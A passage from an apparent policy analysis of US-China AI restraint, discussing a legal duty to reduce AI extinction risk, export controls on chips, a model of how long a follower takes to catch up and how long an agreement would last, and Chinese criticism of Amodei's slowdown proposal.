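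Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for full scientific certainty to act when the possible harm is irreversible. This argument could help diplomats present a limit on AI development as an existing obligation. It would help less with enforcement, since lawyers disagree about what the principle requires and neither the United States nor China accepts the general authority of the International Court of Justice.

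### Do export controls help or hinder restraint?

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. In his September essay, Amodei asks it to go further. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* presents the controls as a way to protect the democracies' lead in compute. A larger lead would let American companies slow down for longer without falling behind.

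Gan's model supports part of this argument. If the follower's own research is a quarter slower, it takes 13.5 months to catch up instead of 12. If the follower instead had as much compute as the leader, a secret programme could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the assumed cost of monitoring. If better security against theft and copying halved the follower's rate of copying, catching up would take 14.9 months. Unlike an export ban, such security would not deprive Chinese customers of chips.

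Chinese officials and commentators see the controls as evidence of bad faith. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke the arms race that both fear.

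The model also contains a version of this objection. The dates given so far assume that the two countries would have equal power after a race. If the leader expected to hold 60% of the power, the follower would gain less from cooperation and have more reason to cheat, and the agreement would last less than three months instead of almost nineteen. Export controls could therefore give the leader more time to respond to cheating but make the follower less willing to accept an agreement.

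The effect of export controls may also fade. Asia Times describes a consensus in China that further controls will only push its companies towards self-sufficiency. A separate Chinese chip industry would be harder for foreign inspectors to monitor than the few factories that now supply most of the world. As long as China still wants foreign chips, the United States could offer to sell it more in return for inspections and a common limit. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", which would leave American negotiators without one of the few things they could offer.
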